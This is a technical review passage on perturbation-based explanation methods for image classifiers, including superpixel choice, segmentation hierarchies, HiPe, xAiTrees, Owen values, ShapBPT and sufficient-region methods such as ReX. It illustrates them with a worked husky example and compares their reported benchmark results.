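The most useful result concerns a known flaw in RVL-CDIP. Many pages carry identification codes specific to a class, and the study cites earlier research in which classifiers' reliance on these codes affected 25 to 50% of predictions. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15 of 60 pages. On those 15, LIME with SLIC ranked it in the top five only 5 times, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. SLIC tends to merge a short code with the blank paper around it, which dilutes the code's effect.

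This comparison favours text boxes because it starts from the pages where they ranked the code first. It does not measure how often SLIC found a code that the text boxes missed. Many of the 15 findings were still probably real, given the earlier evidence that classifiers use the codes.

### Should regions match objects or the classifier?

One view is that regions should match things people recognise. VisuaLIME argues that people see shapes, objects and details rather than pixels, so explanations need to use those units. Recognisable regions also help users think of tests. For example, if a map highlights a dog's collar, a user can test the classifier on a photo of the dog without it. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users outline regions themselves, such as a skin lesion, because automatic superpixels can fail when an image is noisy or one object partly covers another.

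Segmentation models trained on very large image collections can now do much of the work of choosing regions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) describes Explain Any Concept, which gets its regions from Segment Anything, a general segmentation model. The survey also notes that such a method could explain medical images with irrelevant concepts such as cats or trains. *SAM 3* (2025) finds every object that matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", so a user could request regions by name. Someone still has to decide whether the region should be the bus or its wheels. DSEG-LIME, the method in *Beyond Pixels* (2024), instead uses a hierarchy of objects and their parts.

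Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared superpixel algorithms for explaining a network that detects malaria parasites in blood cells. On 85 images, they used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between LIME's top superpixel and the area a person had marked as most relevant. Quickshift scored 0.52 with its default settings and 0.89 after tuning, while Felzenszwalb scored 0.86, SLIC 0.96 and compact watershed 0.98. But the researchers tuned the algorithms to maximise this overlap, and a high overlap with a person's judgement does not show that the explanation is faithful to the network.

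Hartley and colleagues take the opposing view that classifiers may not divide images as people do. They argue that superpixels based on colour can split an area that the network treats as a unit. They therefore added each pixel's gradient to SLIC's measure of distance, so that borders would form between areas of high and low importance to the network. For LIME with 50 superpixels on ResNet-50, this improved the deletion score from 0.126 to 0.108. Using gradients without colour improved it to 0.099.

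That test favours their method, because drawing regions around sensitive pixels means those pixels are deleted sooner. The advantage almost disappeared when they applied SWAG to bird photos and retrained the network after removing the important pixels. On this test, where lower is again better, ordinary superpixels scored 0.173, the combined kind 0.172 and the gradient-only kind 0.179.

The gradients are also a questionable guide to the network because they come from Guided Backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. The borders of these superpixels may therefore partly follow edges in the photo that have little to do with the classifier. However, Hartley and colleagues found that scoring ordinary superpixels by edge strength gave a much worse deletion score than Guided Backpropagation (0.188 compared with 0.119). This suggests that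 their gradients contain more than edges, but it doesn't test where the method draws superpixel borders.

Neither kind of region is inherently more faithful, since hiding any set of pixels correctly measures the effect of replacing them with that fill. Regions that match objects suit a user who already has a question, such as whether the classifier relies on the snow. Regions shaped by the classifier are better for finding unexpected evidence, although building them with Hartley and colleagues' method requires access to gradients. The user then has to work out what the highlighted patch contains, which was easy for the identification codes because they were text.

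### Checking whether a conclusion depends on the regions

The segmentation is worth checking before the scores, because a region that covers both the dog and the snow cannot show which one mattered, and an object split into twenty pieces may not get a large weight anywhere. Laguna and colleagues' tool lets users compare all four superpixel algorithms on brain scans, with 36 ready-made LIME explanations for each of six scans. Such tools also make it easy to keep the explanation that looks most plausible, which may not be the one most faithful to the classifier.

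A fairer comparison changes only the regions. The user can first run LIME several times with one segmentation to see how much the weights vary by chance. They can then switch to another algorithm or a different number of regions, keeping the same fill and using enough masks for the new number of regions. A quick test for a grid of squares is to shift it by half a square. Regions from two segmentations rarely match, so the user can compare the maps pixel by pixel or add up the weights inside an outline of the dog.

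Merging the husky's face and body into one region overturns the claim that the snow matters most in the photo. It even lowers the snow's LIME weight, from 0.175 to 0.15 with equal sample weights. But hiding the snow still lowers the class score by 0.20, because that measurement compares the same two images however the user divides the dog. A user interested in one object can therefore outline it by hand, hide it and run the classifier again.

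## Hierarchies of regions

A segmentation tree lets a user score small and large regions of the same photo without choosing one size. It is a nested set of regions in which each larger region is the union of its children. The whole photo is the root of the tree, and the smallest regions, which have no children, are its leaves. The husky photo divides into dog and snow, and the dog divides into face and body. Hiding each region in turn gives these effects:

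| Region hidden | Children | Occlusion effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photo | Dog and snow | 0.80 |
| Dog | Face and body | 0.70 |
| Snow | None | 0.20 |
| Face | None | 0.10 |
| Body | None | 0.05 |

Hiding the whole dog lowers the score by 0.70, while hiding its parts separately lowers it by only 0.10 and 0.05. This shows that the parts are redundant, which can't be seen in a map of the three leaves. A parent can also have a smaller effect than its children combined. Hiding the whole photo lowers the score by 0.80, but the separate effects of the dog and snow add up to 0.90, because the snow contributes 0.20 when the dog is visible and only 0.10 when it is hidden.

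These extra measurements take few queries. If every region that isn't a leaf has two children, a tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 regions, and scoring them all takes 2n queries, including one for the unaltered photo. For fifty leaves, that is 100 queries, compared with 1,225 for testing every pair of leaves.

The saving is possible because the tree tests only the groups it contains, so the result depends on which regions it joins. There are three ways to join two regions of the husky photo first:

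| Regions joined first | Effect of hiding both | Sum of their separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Face and body | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Body and snow | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Face and snow | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Only the first tree shows that the face and body can replace each other. In the other two, the discrepancy appears only at the root, and a large drop from hiding the entire photo doesn't show which parts are redundant.

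Regions from different levels are also hard to compare, because hiding a larger region removes more of the photo and so tends to have a larger effect. A ranking by occlusion effect would usually put the whole photo first. One solution is to divide each effect by the region's area. Per third of the photo, the dog's effect is 0.35, the whole photo's is 0.27 and the snow's is 0.20, which puts the dog first. But dividing by area can rank a tiny region with a modest effect above a large one that determines the prediction. Methods that use hierarchies differ mainly in how they combine the levels and how much of the tree they examine.

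### HiPe: searching from large blocks to small ones

Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, start from the observation that methods such as RISE spend most of their queries on parts of the photo that have little influence. Their method, Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe), hides large blocks first and examines smaller blocks only where the large ones had a strong effect:

1. Divide the photo into a coarse grid. For a photo 224 pixels wide, this is 8 by 8 cells of 28 pixels each.
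2. Hide each block of two by two cells in turn, filling it with its own mean colour. Neighbouring blocks overlap by half, so a feature on the border of one block can lie inside another.
3. Add each drop in the class score to the importance map, over the area of the hidden block. If the score rises, add zero.
4. Find the mid-range of the map, which is halfway between its lowest and highest values.
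5. Halve the size of the cells and repeat the process, hiding only those blocks where some part of the map reaches the mid-range. Stop when the cells reach a minimum size or no block qualifies.

On a 224-pixel photo, the blocks would be 56, 28 and 14 pixels wide. Testing all of them would take 49 + 225 + 961 = 1,235 queries, most of them for the smallest blocks. HiPe skips the small blocks wherever the map is below the mid-range.

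The mid-range is very sensitive to outliers, which Cooper and colleagues consider an advantage. If one spot has a value of 0.60 and everything else is close to zero, the mid-range is about 0.30 and only the area around that spot qualifies. The mean would be close to zero, so many more blocks would qualify. In a test on artificial images, with a sum of pixel values in place of a classifier, the two rules gave comparable maps, but the mid-range rule needed far fewer queries.

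HiPe's blocks overlap, so they don't form a strict tree, but we can still apply its rule to the husky photo. Suppose the first two blocks cover the dog and the snow, with effects of 0.70 and 0.20. Only the dog's effect exceeds the mid-range of 0.45, so HiPe divides only that block further. Adding each part's effect to the dog's 0.70 gives the face 0.80 and the body 0.75, while the snow stays at 0.20. The dog now ranks first in the map because each part keeps the score of the larger block that contained it.

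If the first blocks had instead separated the face from the body, HiPe would examine the snow further and skip the dog, the same problem that WaFR has with redundant evidence. The first blocks must therefore be large enough to cover redundant parts together. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a microwave and an oven that matter more together than separately. HiPe hides only one area at a time, so it cannot detect this combined effect if the two objects are far apart.

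The mid-range rule can also discard a block whose parts have opposite effects. Suppose a classifier gives a photo a husky score of 0.60. Hiding a patch of fur lowers the score to 0.35, and hiding a nearby patch that looks like a wolf raises it to 0.85. If hiding both leaves the score at 0.60, the block containing them has zero effect. As long as some other block has an effect, HiPe would discard this one without testing its parts separately, although each patch changes the score by 0.25. Partial cancellation can have the same result, because HiPe drops any block whose part of the map falls below the mid-range.

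The overlap between blocks gives some protection. If the two patches lie in different cells, a neighbouring block will usually cover the fur without the wolf-like patch, and that block's effect of 0.25 may be enough to qualify. The risk is therefore greatest for patches that share a cell, which at the first level are within about 28 pixels of each other.

HiPe's fill causes a similar problem, because the mean colour barely changes a smooth patch such as snow. The patch then scores too low, as it would in plain occlusion, and HiPe also doesn't examine it more closely. Cooper and colleagues chose the mean colour because it scored about 1% better than a blur or a fixed colour on one benchmark, but the method works with other fills.

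That benchmark was the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest point of a map falls inside the labelled object. Cooper and colleagues point out that it rewards maps that match human expectations. A classifier may recognise a fridge partly by the microwave next to it, and a faithful map whose brightest point fell on the microwave would count as a miss. They also ran insertion and deletion tests. The table shows their results for a ResNet50 on COCO's photos of everyday scenes. Extremal Perturbation is a later version of Fong and Vedaldi's mask search.

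| Method | Seconds per map | Pointing game | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPe | 0.94 | 54.6% | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| RISE | 25.87 | 55.6% | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 53.4 | 55.7% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 57.3% | 0.67 | 0.41 |

HiPe was about 28 times as fast as RISE here and about 25 times as fast on a second collection, VOC. Its maps were of similar quality, better on insertion and slightly worse on the other two measures. HiPe may have done better on insertion partly because that test started from a blurred photo, which the mean-colour blocks HiPe uses as fill resemble. The deletion test used a fixed colour, and HiPe did slightly worse than RISE on it.

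HiPe's speed-up over RISE depends on how many masks RISE uses, since fewer masks would make RISE faster but noisier. HiPe has no random element, so it returns the same map every time. Grad-CAM was much faster than either and scored highest in the pointing game, so HiPe is most useful when a user can't access the network's internals or needs finer detail than Grad-CAM's coarse grid can show.

### xAiTrees: combining scores from every level

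Square blocks can cut across objects. The xAiTrees method of Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (*Reasoning with trees*, 2024) instead builds a tree of irregular regions and scores every region above a minimum size. A journal version, *Explaining with Trees*, followed in 2026, but the results below are from the 2024 preprint.

The tree is built from single pixels by repeatedly merging the most similar neighbouring regions. Similarity can be measured with an edge detector, so that regions follow the outlines people would see. It can also be based on pixel scores that a gradient method such as Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation computes for the classifier, so that regions follow what the network responds to. The second option requires access to the network's gradients.

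The method then hides each region and measures the effect in one of two ways. The first is the absolute change in the class's logit, which doesn't distinguish regions that support the class from regions that count against it. The second, CaOC, ranks a set of photos by their output for the class, hides the region in the photo being explained, and counts how many places that photo moves. If a husky photo falls from 10th to 60th place when the snow is hidden, the snow scores 50.

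CaOC makes an effect easier to judge against the classifier's usual outputs, but its score depends on the photos in the set. When many photos have almost the same output, a tiny change in one photo's output can move it past many others.

A tree has too many high-scoring regions to show them all, and a parent and child often score highly for the same reason. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore measure a region's persistence, or how far its score stands out from those around it in the tree. If a threshold is lowered from the highest score to the lowest, each region appears when the threshold passes its score and joins any parent or child that has already appeared.

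Suppose two regions have peak scores of 0.60 and 0.35, and the lowest score on the path between them is 0.30. The second peak appears when the threshold falls to 0.35 and joins the first peak's group at 0.30, so its persistence is only 0.05. The first peak remains after the merge, so its persistence is much higher.

Persistence adds little for the husky photo. The effects shrink at every step down the tree, from 0.80 for the whole photo to 0.70 for the dog and 0.10 for the face, so the only peak is at the root. Persistence is more useful when a region has a larger effect than its parent, which can happen when the parent also contains evidence against the class.

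The last step adds up persistence from the root to the leaves, so that small regions inherit importance from larger ones. Rodrigues and colleagues explain this with a photo of a dog and its owner. If eyes are important to the classifier, the eyes of both may stand out. But if the dog's whole face is also important and the owner's is not, the sum ranks the dog's eyes higher.

However, inheritance can make a region look important even if hiding it alone has no effect. For example, if the region around the dog includes its lead, the lead inherits the dog's importance. A leaf's brightness on such a map may come entirely from a larger region, so a user who wants to make a claim about the leaf should hide it separately.

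Showing several levels can help explain a mistake. When a network labelled a photo of a cat "dishwasher", an xAiTrees map first highlighted the sink. As Rodrigues and colleagues restricted the map to the most important regions, only the cat's dish remained.

### How much of the improvement comes from hiding more?

Rodrigues and colleagues compared xAiTrees with other methods on 512 photos of cats and dogs and on 10,000 small CIFAR-10 images. For each explanation, they hid the highest-scoring regions and counted how often the predicted class changed. They then hid everything except those regions. Finally, they divided the change in the network's output by the number of hidden pixels. The table gives results for VGG-16 on the cats and dogs. The tree variants differ in what they use to build the tree and to score its regions.

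| Method | Class changed with selection hidden (higher is better) | Class changed with only selection kept (lower is better) | Effect per hidden pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window occlusion | 5% | 47% | 0.0046 |
| Grad-CAM | 7% | 51% | 0.0011 |
| LIME | 7% | 16% | 0.00090 |
| Tree from edges, occlusion | 51% | 11% | 0.00023 |
| Tree from Guided Backpropagation, occlusion | 63% | 4% | 0.00086 |
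| Tree from Guided Backpropagation, CaOC | 56% | 38% | 0.0052 |

In the first column, the best tree variant shown scored 63%, compared with 7% for LIME and 5% for occlusion. But the effect per hidden pixel was about five times as high for occlusion as for that variant, which suggests that the tree's selections were larger and that part of the 63% comes from hiding more of the photo.

The size of the hidden area can strongly affect how often the class changes. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, hiding the area selected by Grad-CAM changed the class in 47% of images, compared with 41% for the best tree variant in the main comparison. Rodrigues and colleagues note that Grad-CAM had hidden almost the whole image in most cases.

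However, area probably doesn't explain everything. A network that sees only fill gives every photo the same label, so with equal numbers of cats and dogs, hiding everything would change the class about half the time. The 63% is higher, which suggests that hiding the tree's selections removed evidence for the predicted class and left some for the other. By the same reasoning, the selections from occlusion and Grad-CAM were almost useless on their own, because keeping only those regions changed the class about as often as keeping nothing would.

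The per-pixel figures also require caution. For the variant that scored 63%, the standard deviation is about 18 times the mean, so a few photos with very small selections could account for much of the average. The CaOC variant had a larger effect per pixel than occlusion and still changed the class in 56% of photos, although its selections were sufficient on their own much less often. On CIFAR-10, several tree variants, including the one based on Guided Backpropagation and occlusion, also had a larger effect per pixel than plain occlusion.

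The comparison also put occlusion at a disadvantage by using a window only 14 pixels wide on the cat and dog images. A wider one might have done better. A test that hid the same number of pixels for every method would separate the quality of the ranking from the size of the selection.

Rodrigues and colleagues tried 120 combinations of xAiTrees settings on the cat and dog photos, varying the tree, similarity measure, minimum region size and scoring rule. For VGG-16, the proportion of photos whose predicted class changed ranged from 7% to 64%. Much of the advantage therefore depends on good settings, which they chose using the same data.

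Building the tree from the classifier's gradients seems to account for part of the improvement, since the figure rose from 51% with edges to 63% with Guided Backpropagation. As with Hartley and colleagues' superpixels, borders drawn from Guided Backpropagation may have little to do with the classifier. This matters less here than in an importance map, because xAiTrees still hides each region and measures the result. A poor border can mix two kinds of evidence in one region, but it cannot make an irrelevant region affect the output.

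In *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues object to using the classifier to choose the units of its own explanation. They warn that this can create a "short-circuit", so they build their hierarchies independently of the classifier. Their method treats the regions as inputs to a decoder that reconstructs the photo, then traces importance back from the class, through the classifier and the decoder, to the regions. This avoids LIME's surrogate model but requires a way to trace importance through the classifier.

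A tree that is independent of the classifier also allows a fair comparison of two classifiers on the same photo, because the regions are identical. A tree based on gradients would differ for each classifier.

### DSEG-LIME: objects and their parts

LIME normally fixes its regions before it runs the classifier. If those regions split a dog into pieces with small weights, the user cannot tell that a larger region would have mattered more. *Beyond Pixels* addresses this with DSEG-LIME, which takes its regions from a foundation model, a large model trained on a wide range of data. The user also controls how finely its hierarchy of regions divides the image, for example into whole objects or their parts.

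In the husky photo, LIME with equal sample weights gives the whole dog a weight of 0.65, which equals the sum of the weights it gives the face and body separately. The weights therefore don't reveal any redundancy between the face and body. But R² drops from 0.99 to 0.79 when the dog is split into face and body, a sign that a sum of separate contributions no longer describes the classifier well. A user has to compare the two levels to see this drop, and could then test the face and body together and separately.

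DSEG-LIME's regions are also easier to name than a superpixel that covers half an ear and some of the background. But a foundation model that recognises objects will not necessarily make a separate region for a texture, a shadow or part of a camera's watermark. If the classifier relies on one of these features, LIME can only attribute its effect to the region that contains it. A finer level of the hierarchy helps only if it separates the feature from its surroundings.

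### Owen values: dividing the score down a tree

HiPe and xAiTrees credit a leaf with the effects of larger regions, so the scores on their maps don't add up to the change in the class score. Owen values, a version of Shapley values for a hierarchy, do add up to that change.

The calculation follows the tree. At each level, a region has one sibling, and the method averages two cases, one with the sibling visible and one with it hidden. For the husky's face, it first considers the snow visible and hidden, then the body visible and hidden, which gives four cases:

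| Body | Snow | Score without face | Score with face | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Hidden | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Visible | Visible | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The average is 0.35, which is the Owen value of the face. The same calculation gives 0.30 for the body. The snow's sibling is the whole dog, so there are only two cases to average. Adding the snow raises the score by 0.10 when the dog is hidden and by 0.20 when it is visible, so the snow's Owen value is 0.15. The three values add up to 0.80, as the Shapley values do.

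The ordinary Shapley values were 0.34, 0.29 and 0.17. They differ slightly from the Owen values because they also count cases in which the snow is added when only one part of the dog is visible. Owen values measure the snow's contribution only when the dog is entirely visible or entirely hidden.

The values depend on the tree, but less than occlusion effects do:

| Regions joined first | Face | Body | Snow |
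|---|---|---|---|
| Face and body | 0.350 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Body and snow | 0.325 | 0.300 | 0.175 |
| Face and snow | 0.350 | 0.275 | 0.175 |

The face ranks first and the snow last with all three trees, and averaging the three rows gives the Shapley values. By contrast, comparing the occlusion effects of parents and children reveals the redundancy between face and body only with the first tree. Owen values are less sensitive to a bad tree, but they cannot show redundancy even with a good one, because children's values always add up to their parent's.

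Using a tree greatly reduces the number of masks. In a balanced tree of depth d, the number of queries needed for exact Owen values grows with 4^d. With 64 leaves, d is 6 and 4^d is 4,096, while exact Shapley values would require about 1.8 × 10^19 masks. But if each of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a small photo is a leaf, exact Owen values would still take billions of queries.

Practical methods therefore start at the root and split the region with the largest total value, then the next largest, until they have used a fixed number of queries. They divide the value of any unsplit region equally among its pixels. For the husky photo, the first four queries give the dog 0.65 and the snow 0.15. If the method stopped there, the face and body would each get 0.325, since they have equal areas. Four more queries give the exact values, 0.35 for the face and 0.30 for the body.

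The Partition Explainer in the SHAP library uses this strategy with rectangles, cutting each one in half along its longer side. Rectangles seldom match the shapes of objects, so the method may need many cuts to separate a dog from its background. The computation required increases steeply with each level.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, replace the rectangles with a binary partition tree that follows the content of the photo. The algorithm starts with single pixels and merges two neighbouring regions at a time, always choosing the pair with the smallest value of

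colour range × area × √perimeter.

The colour range, area and perimeter are all those of the merged region. The colour range is the sum, over the red, green and blue channels, of the squared difference between the highest and lowest values. Multiplying by area makes the algorithm merge small regions earlier, which keeps the tree fairly balanced, and the perimeter term makes ragged shapes less likely. Once the tree is complete, ShapBPT works down from the root and splits the regions with the largest values.

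The tree depends only on the photo, so building it requires no classifier queries, and the classifier doesn't affect the order of merges. White fur and snow, for example, may merge early because their combined colour range is small, and ShapBPT would then need extra splits to separate them. Unlike LIME with fixed superpixels, it can separate them if the budget allows.

Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with the rectangular version, LIME and several gradient methods in seven experiments. The networks included a ResNet50, two vision transformers, an object detector and a system that finds defects in hazelnuts. The tests measured how the output changed as regions appeared or disappeared, and how well the maps matched labelled objects. ShapBPT did better than the rectangular version across the experiments and, with only 100 queries, better than most of the other methods.

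The comparison with rectangles is the most informative, because both methods use the same formula and budget and differ only in the tree. The comparison with LIME is less even, because Rashid and colleagues set the number of LIME regions to a fifth of the number of queries. A run with 1,000 queries therefore had 200 regions, and LIME might have scored better with fewer.

Scoring maps by how well they match labelled objects also favours a method whose regions follow outlines. The usual objection to such scoring is that the classifier might rely on the background. One of the seven experiments avoided this problem by using an artificial model whose output was the proportion of the object's pixels that were visible, so the correct map was known. But that map covered exactly one object, which is the easiest case for a tree whose regions follow outlines. A classifier that relied on a strip of background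 along one side of the object would be a harder test.

The same caution applies to a result for Swin, one of the transformers. Most methods gave a lot of importance to the background, while ShapBPT's maps concentrated on the object. Rashid and colleagues treat the cleaner maps as better. They may be, but the other maps could also be right if the network uses the background. Hiding the background and running the network again would help show whether it does.

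ShapBPT's rule for choosing splits has the same weakness as HiPe's. If one child has a value of 0.25 and the other −0.25, their parent's total is zero, and the method may use its whole budget on other regions. The map would then show the parent's area as unimportant. Splitting some regions regardless of their total would reduce this risk but give less detail elsewhere.

A foundation model could supply a tree of recognisable objects in place of one based on colour, but Owen values need a strict hierarchy, in which the children of each region cover it completely without overlapping. Rashid and colleagues note that Segment Anything doesn't produce such a hierarchy, and they leave combining it with Owen values for future work. When they used Segment Anything instead of quickshift to supply LIME's regions, the results improved but the method was much slower.

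## Importance thresholds: deciding which regions to show

LIME and xAiTrees usually show the user only the highest-scoring regions of a photo. The display threshold is the rule that selects them. It is easy to confuse with two other thresholds:

| Threshold | What it decides | Example in the husky photo |
|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | Whether the classifier still predicts the class | A husky score of 0.50 |
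| Refinement threshold | Whether a method divides a region further | HiPe's mid-range, 0.45 when the first blocks are dog and snow |
| Display threshold | Whether the user sees a region | An occlusion effect of at least 0.15 |

Changing the display threshold changes which regions appear in the picture but not their scores. Changing the refinement threshold can also change the scores, because the method doesn't test the parts of a region that it doesn't divide. Neither threshold has a fixed relation to the decision threshold. For example, the snow has the largest occlusion effect in the husky photo and would pass most display thresholds, but hiding it leaves a husky score of 0.70 and doesn't change the prediction.

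### Four display rules

The simplest rule shows the K regions with the highest scores. Others show a top percentage, a fixed area of the photo, or every region above a minimum score. Even with three regions, the choice of rule and method changes what the user sees:

| Display rule | Occlusion | LIME, equal sample weights |
|---|---|---|
| Top region | Snow | Face |
| Top two regions | Snow and face | Face and body |
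| Score of at least 0.15 | Snow | Face, body and snow |

A user shown only the top region would conclude from occlusion that the classifier relies on snow, and from LIME that it relies on the dog's face.

Top K always shows K regions, however many matter. With K = 10, as in LIME's guitar and Labrador example, the explanation of a photo in which only one superpixel affects the prediction still shows nine others, probably selected because of noise. The area shown also varies, because ten quickshift superpixels might cover a twentieth of one photo and half of another.

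A percentage cutoff adapts to the number of regions, but using one still means assuming that the same share matters in every photo. When Rodrigues and colleagues tested methods that assign scores, they hid the parts of the image with the top 25% of scores. They did not apply this cutoff to LIME, which already returns a selection. "Top 25%" can mean a quarter of the regions, a quarter of the pixels, or every region that scores at least 75% of the maximum, and these definitions can select very different parts of the image.

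Showing a fixed area is the fairest rule for comparing methods. It is less suitable for explaining a single photo, because it cuts off part of a large object and includes background around a small one.

A minimum score can show many regions or none, and how many it shows is useful information. But the same minimum means different things for different methods. A minimum of 0.50 would hide every region in the husky's occlusion map and show every region in its RISE map. xAiTrees uses a minimum score, and Rodrigues and colleagues say users have to find a suitable one by experiment. The choice can change which object a map highlights, as it did in their "dishwasher" photo, so a user who tries several thresholds and keeps the most convincing map is partly choosing the explanation.

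### Sufficient and destroying regions

The classifier's output can instead determine how much to show. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) defines two regions this way. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification on its own, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

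The smallest sufficient region and the destroying region can look very different. In a photo of several seals, the smallest sufficient region contained parts of one seal's face, including its whiskers. The classifier was over 90% confident in "seal", although Dabkowski and Gal thought a person would struggle to recognise the animal. The destroying region was much larger, because it had to remove the evidence from all the seals.

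Suppose the classifier predicts "husky" when the score is at least 0.50. The face alone scores 0.65 and the body alone scores 0.60. They have equal areas, so the photo has two smallest sufficient regions. It has only one smallest destroying region, the face and body together, because hiding just one leaves the other visible, and that is enough for the prediction. None of these regions includes the snow, although occlusion ranks it first.

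Changing the score requirement changes which regions qualify. In the next table, a region is minimal if no smaller part of it meets the requirement.

| Required husky score | Minimal sufficient regions | Minimal destroying regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Face; body | Face and body |
| 0.62 | Face; body and snow | Face and body; face and snow |
| 0.75 | Face and snow; body and snow | Snow; face and body |
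| 0.81 | Face and snow | Face; snow |

The snow is irrelevant at a threshold of 0.50 but part of every sufficient region at 0.75. Both results are correct, because the classifier can recognise the dog without the snow but is more than 75% confident only when the snow is visible.

The second row shows that a minimal explanation isn't always the smallest. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes subset-minimal explanations, from which no feature can be dropped, from cardinally minimal ones, which use the fewest features possible. At 0.62, the body and snow together are subset-minimal because neither is enough without the other, but the face is enough on its own.

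In every row, each destroying region overlaps each sufficient region. Kelly and Chockler (2025) prove in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* that this must happen if revealing more of the image never undoes the prediction. This is why redundancy makes destroying regions large. If five separate parts of a photo are each sufficient, a destroying region must include part of each.

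Dabkowski and Gal looked for a single region that is both sufficient and destroying. For a mask M, they minimise

λ₁ × roughness of M + λ₂ × area of M − log f(kept region) + λ₃ × f(everything else)^λ₄,

where the λs are constants that balance the four terms. In the husky photo, the dog meets both requirements at 0.50, with a score of 0.70 when kept alone and 0.20 when hidden. Instead of searching afresh for each photo, Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to produce the mask in one step, at more than 100 photos per second. They varied the fill during training between blur and random colours with noise, so that the network could not exploit one particular fill. The result is still a prediction of which region will work, but checking it takes only two queries to the classifier.

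### The best region of each size

Fong and Vedaldi's original mask search balanced the class score against the hidden area, and users had no obvious way to choose the balance. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the area instead. For each area a, they search for the smooth mask m_a that keeps that share of the photo and gives the highest score. They then choose

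a* = the smallest a for which f(photo kept by m_a) ≥ f₀,

where f₀ is a target score. For the husky, the best third of the photo is the face, with a score of 0.65, and the best two-thirds are the face and snow, with 0.85. A target of 0.50 therefore selects the face, while a target of 0.90 requires the whole photo.

Fong and colleagues set the target to the whole photo's score, measuring scores as logits and blurring the hidden areas. This target still often produced a compact region, because part of a photo can score higher than the whole. In a photo of a porcupine, for example, the best 15% scored higher than the full photo. Blurring the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything.

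A mask chosen this way is meant to be the smallest that reaches the target. That holds only if the search found the best mask at each size, which gradient descent cannot guarantee. In the main experiments, Fong and colleagues also tried only six sizes, from 5% to 80% of the photo, so a* is the smallest of those six that reached the target.

They report that the score rose steadily with the size of the mask, up to a*, for 98.45% of ImageNet validation photos. The test compares only the best masks of a few sizes, so it doesn't show that revealing more of a photo almost never lowers the score. Kelly and Chockler found a region of a ladybug photo that was sufficient for the label "ladybug" on its own, but adding 20 pixels or fewer from the same photo changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

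### Causal explanations and partly hidden objects

When something blocks the middle of an object, the evidence may lie in separate pieces on either side. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) argues that explanations should allow for this, and tests a causal method on ImageNet photos with part of the object masked. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues give a fuller account in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024). They treat each pixel's visibility as a possible cause of the label, and define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the classifier's top label when a fill replaces the rest.

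Finding such a set exactly would take too long, so their tool, ReX, approximates it:

1. Divide the photo at random into four rectangles and run the classifier on their combinations.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility score, which is higher if it needs fewer other rectangles to keep the label.
3. Divide the rectangles with high responsibility into four again. If two rectangles are needed together, keep one visible while dividing the other. Stop when the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
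4. Repeat from 20 random starting divisions and average the results to rank the pixels.
5. Starting from an image made entirely of fill, reveal pixels in that order until the original label returns.

Step 3 applies a refinement threshold and step 5 applies the classifier's decision, which leaves no display threshold for the user to set.

In one photo, a person stands in front of the middle of a bus. ReX found high responsibility on both sides of the person. The rear tyre was sufficient for the label "bus", and so was the front tyre combined with a tiny piece of the rear one.

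Chockler and colleagues also placed black patches over photos without changing their labels, then measured how much of each explanation avoided the patch. For a ResNet50, 97% of the ReX explanations avoided it, compared with 89% for LIME and 85% for Grad-CAM. KernelSHAP reached 92% with selections that covered two-thirds of the photo, so a figure near 90% may be little better than picking pixels at random. A black patch can influence a classifier, so an explanation that includes it is not necessarily wrong.

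On ordinary ImageNet photos, revealing pixels in ReX's order recovered ResNet50's label with an average of 3.3% of the image, compared with 6.5% for LIME's order and 10.3% for RISE's. With a vision transformer, ReX's order took 17%. The comparison favours ReX, whose ranking is designed for this task, but it shows that LIME and RISE rank many unnecessary pixels ahead of necessary ones.

### How confident a sufficient region should be

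With 1,000 classes, a label can rank first even with a very low probability. Kelly and Chockler give the example of a photo that ResNet50 labelled "washbasin" with a score of 0.60. ReX found a tiny region that kept the label, but with a score of only 0.04. Such a region is sufficient by definition, but it is poor evidence of what made the classifier confident.

They therefore also require the region's score to reach a chosen fraction δ of the original. They define a complete explanation as a minimal region that keeps the label when shown alone and changes it when hidden. For the washbasin, a complete region scored 0.757, higher than the whole photo, and hiding it changed the label to "toilet seat". *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies sufficient and complete explanations to medical images.

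Whether a region is sufficient also depends on what replaces the hidden pixels, and ReX normally tests one fixed value. Logic-based explanations meet a much stronger condition, which is that the label must stay the same whatever the other pixels contain. Kelly and Chockler note that methods for finding such explanations efficiently rely on assumptions that image classifiers do not meet.

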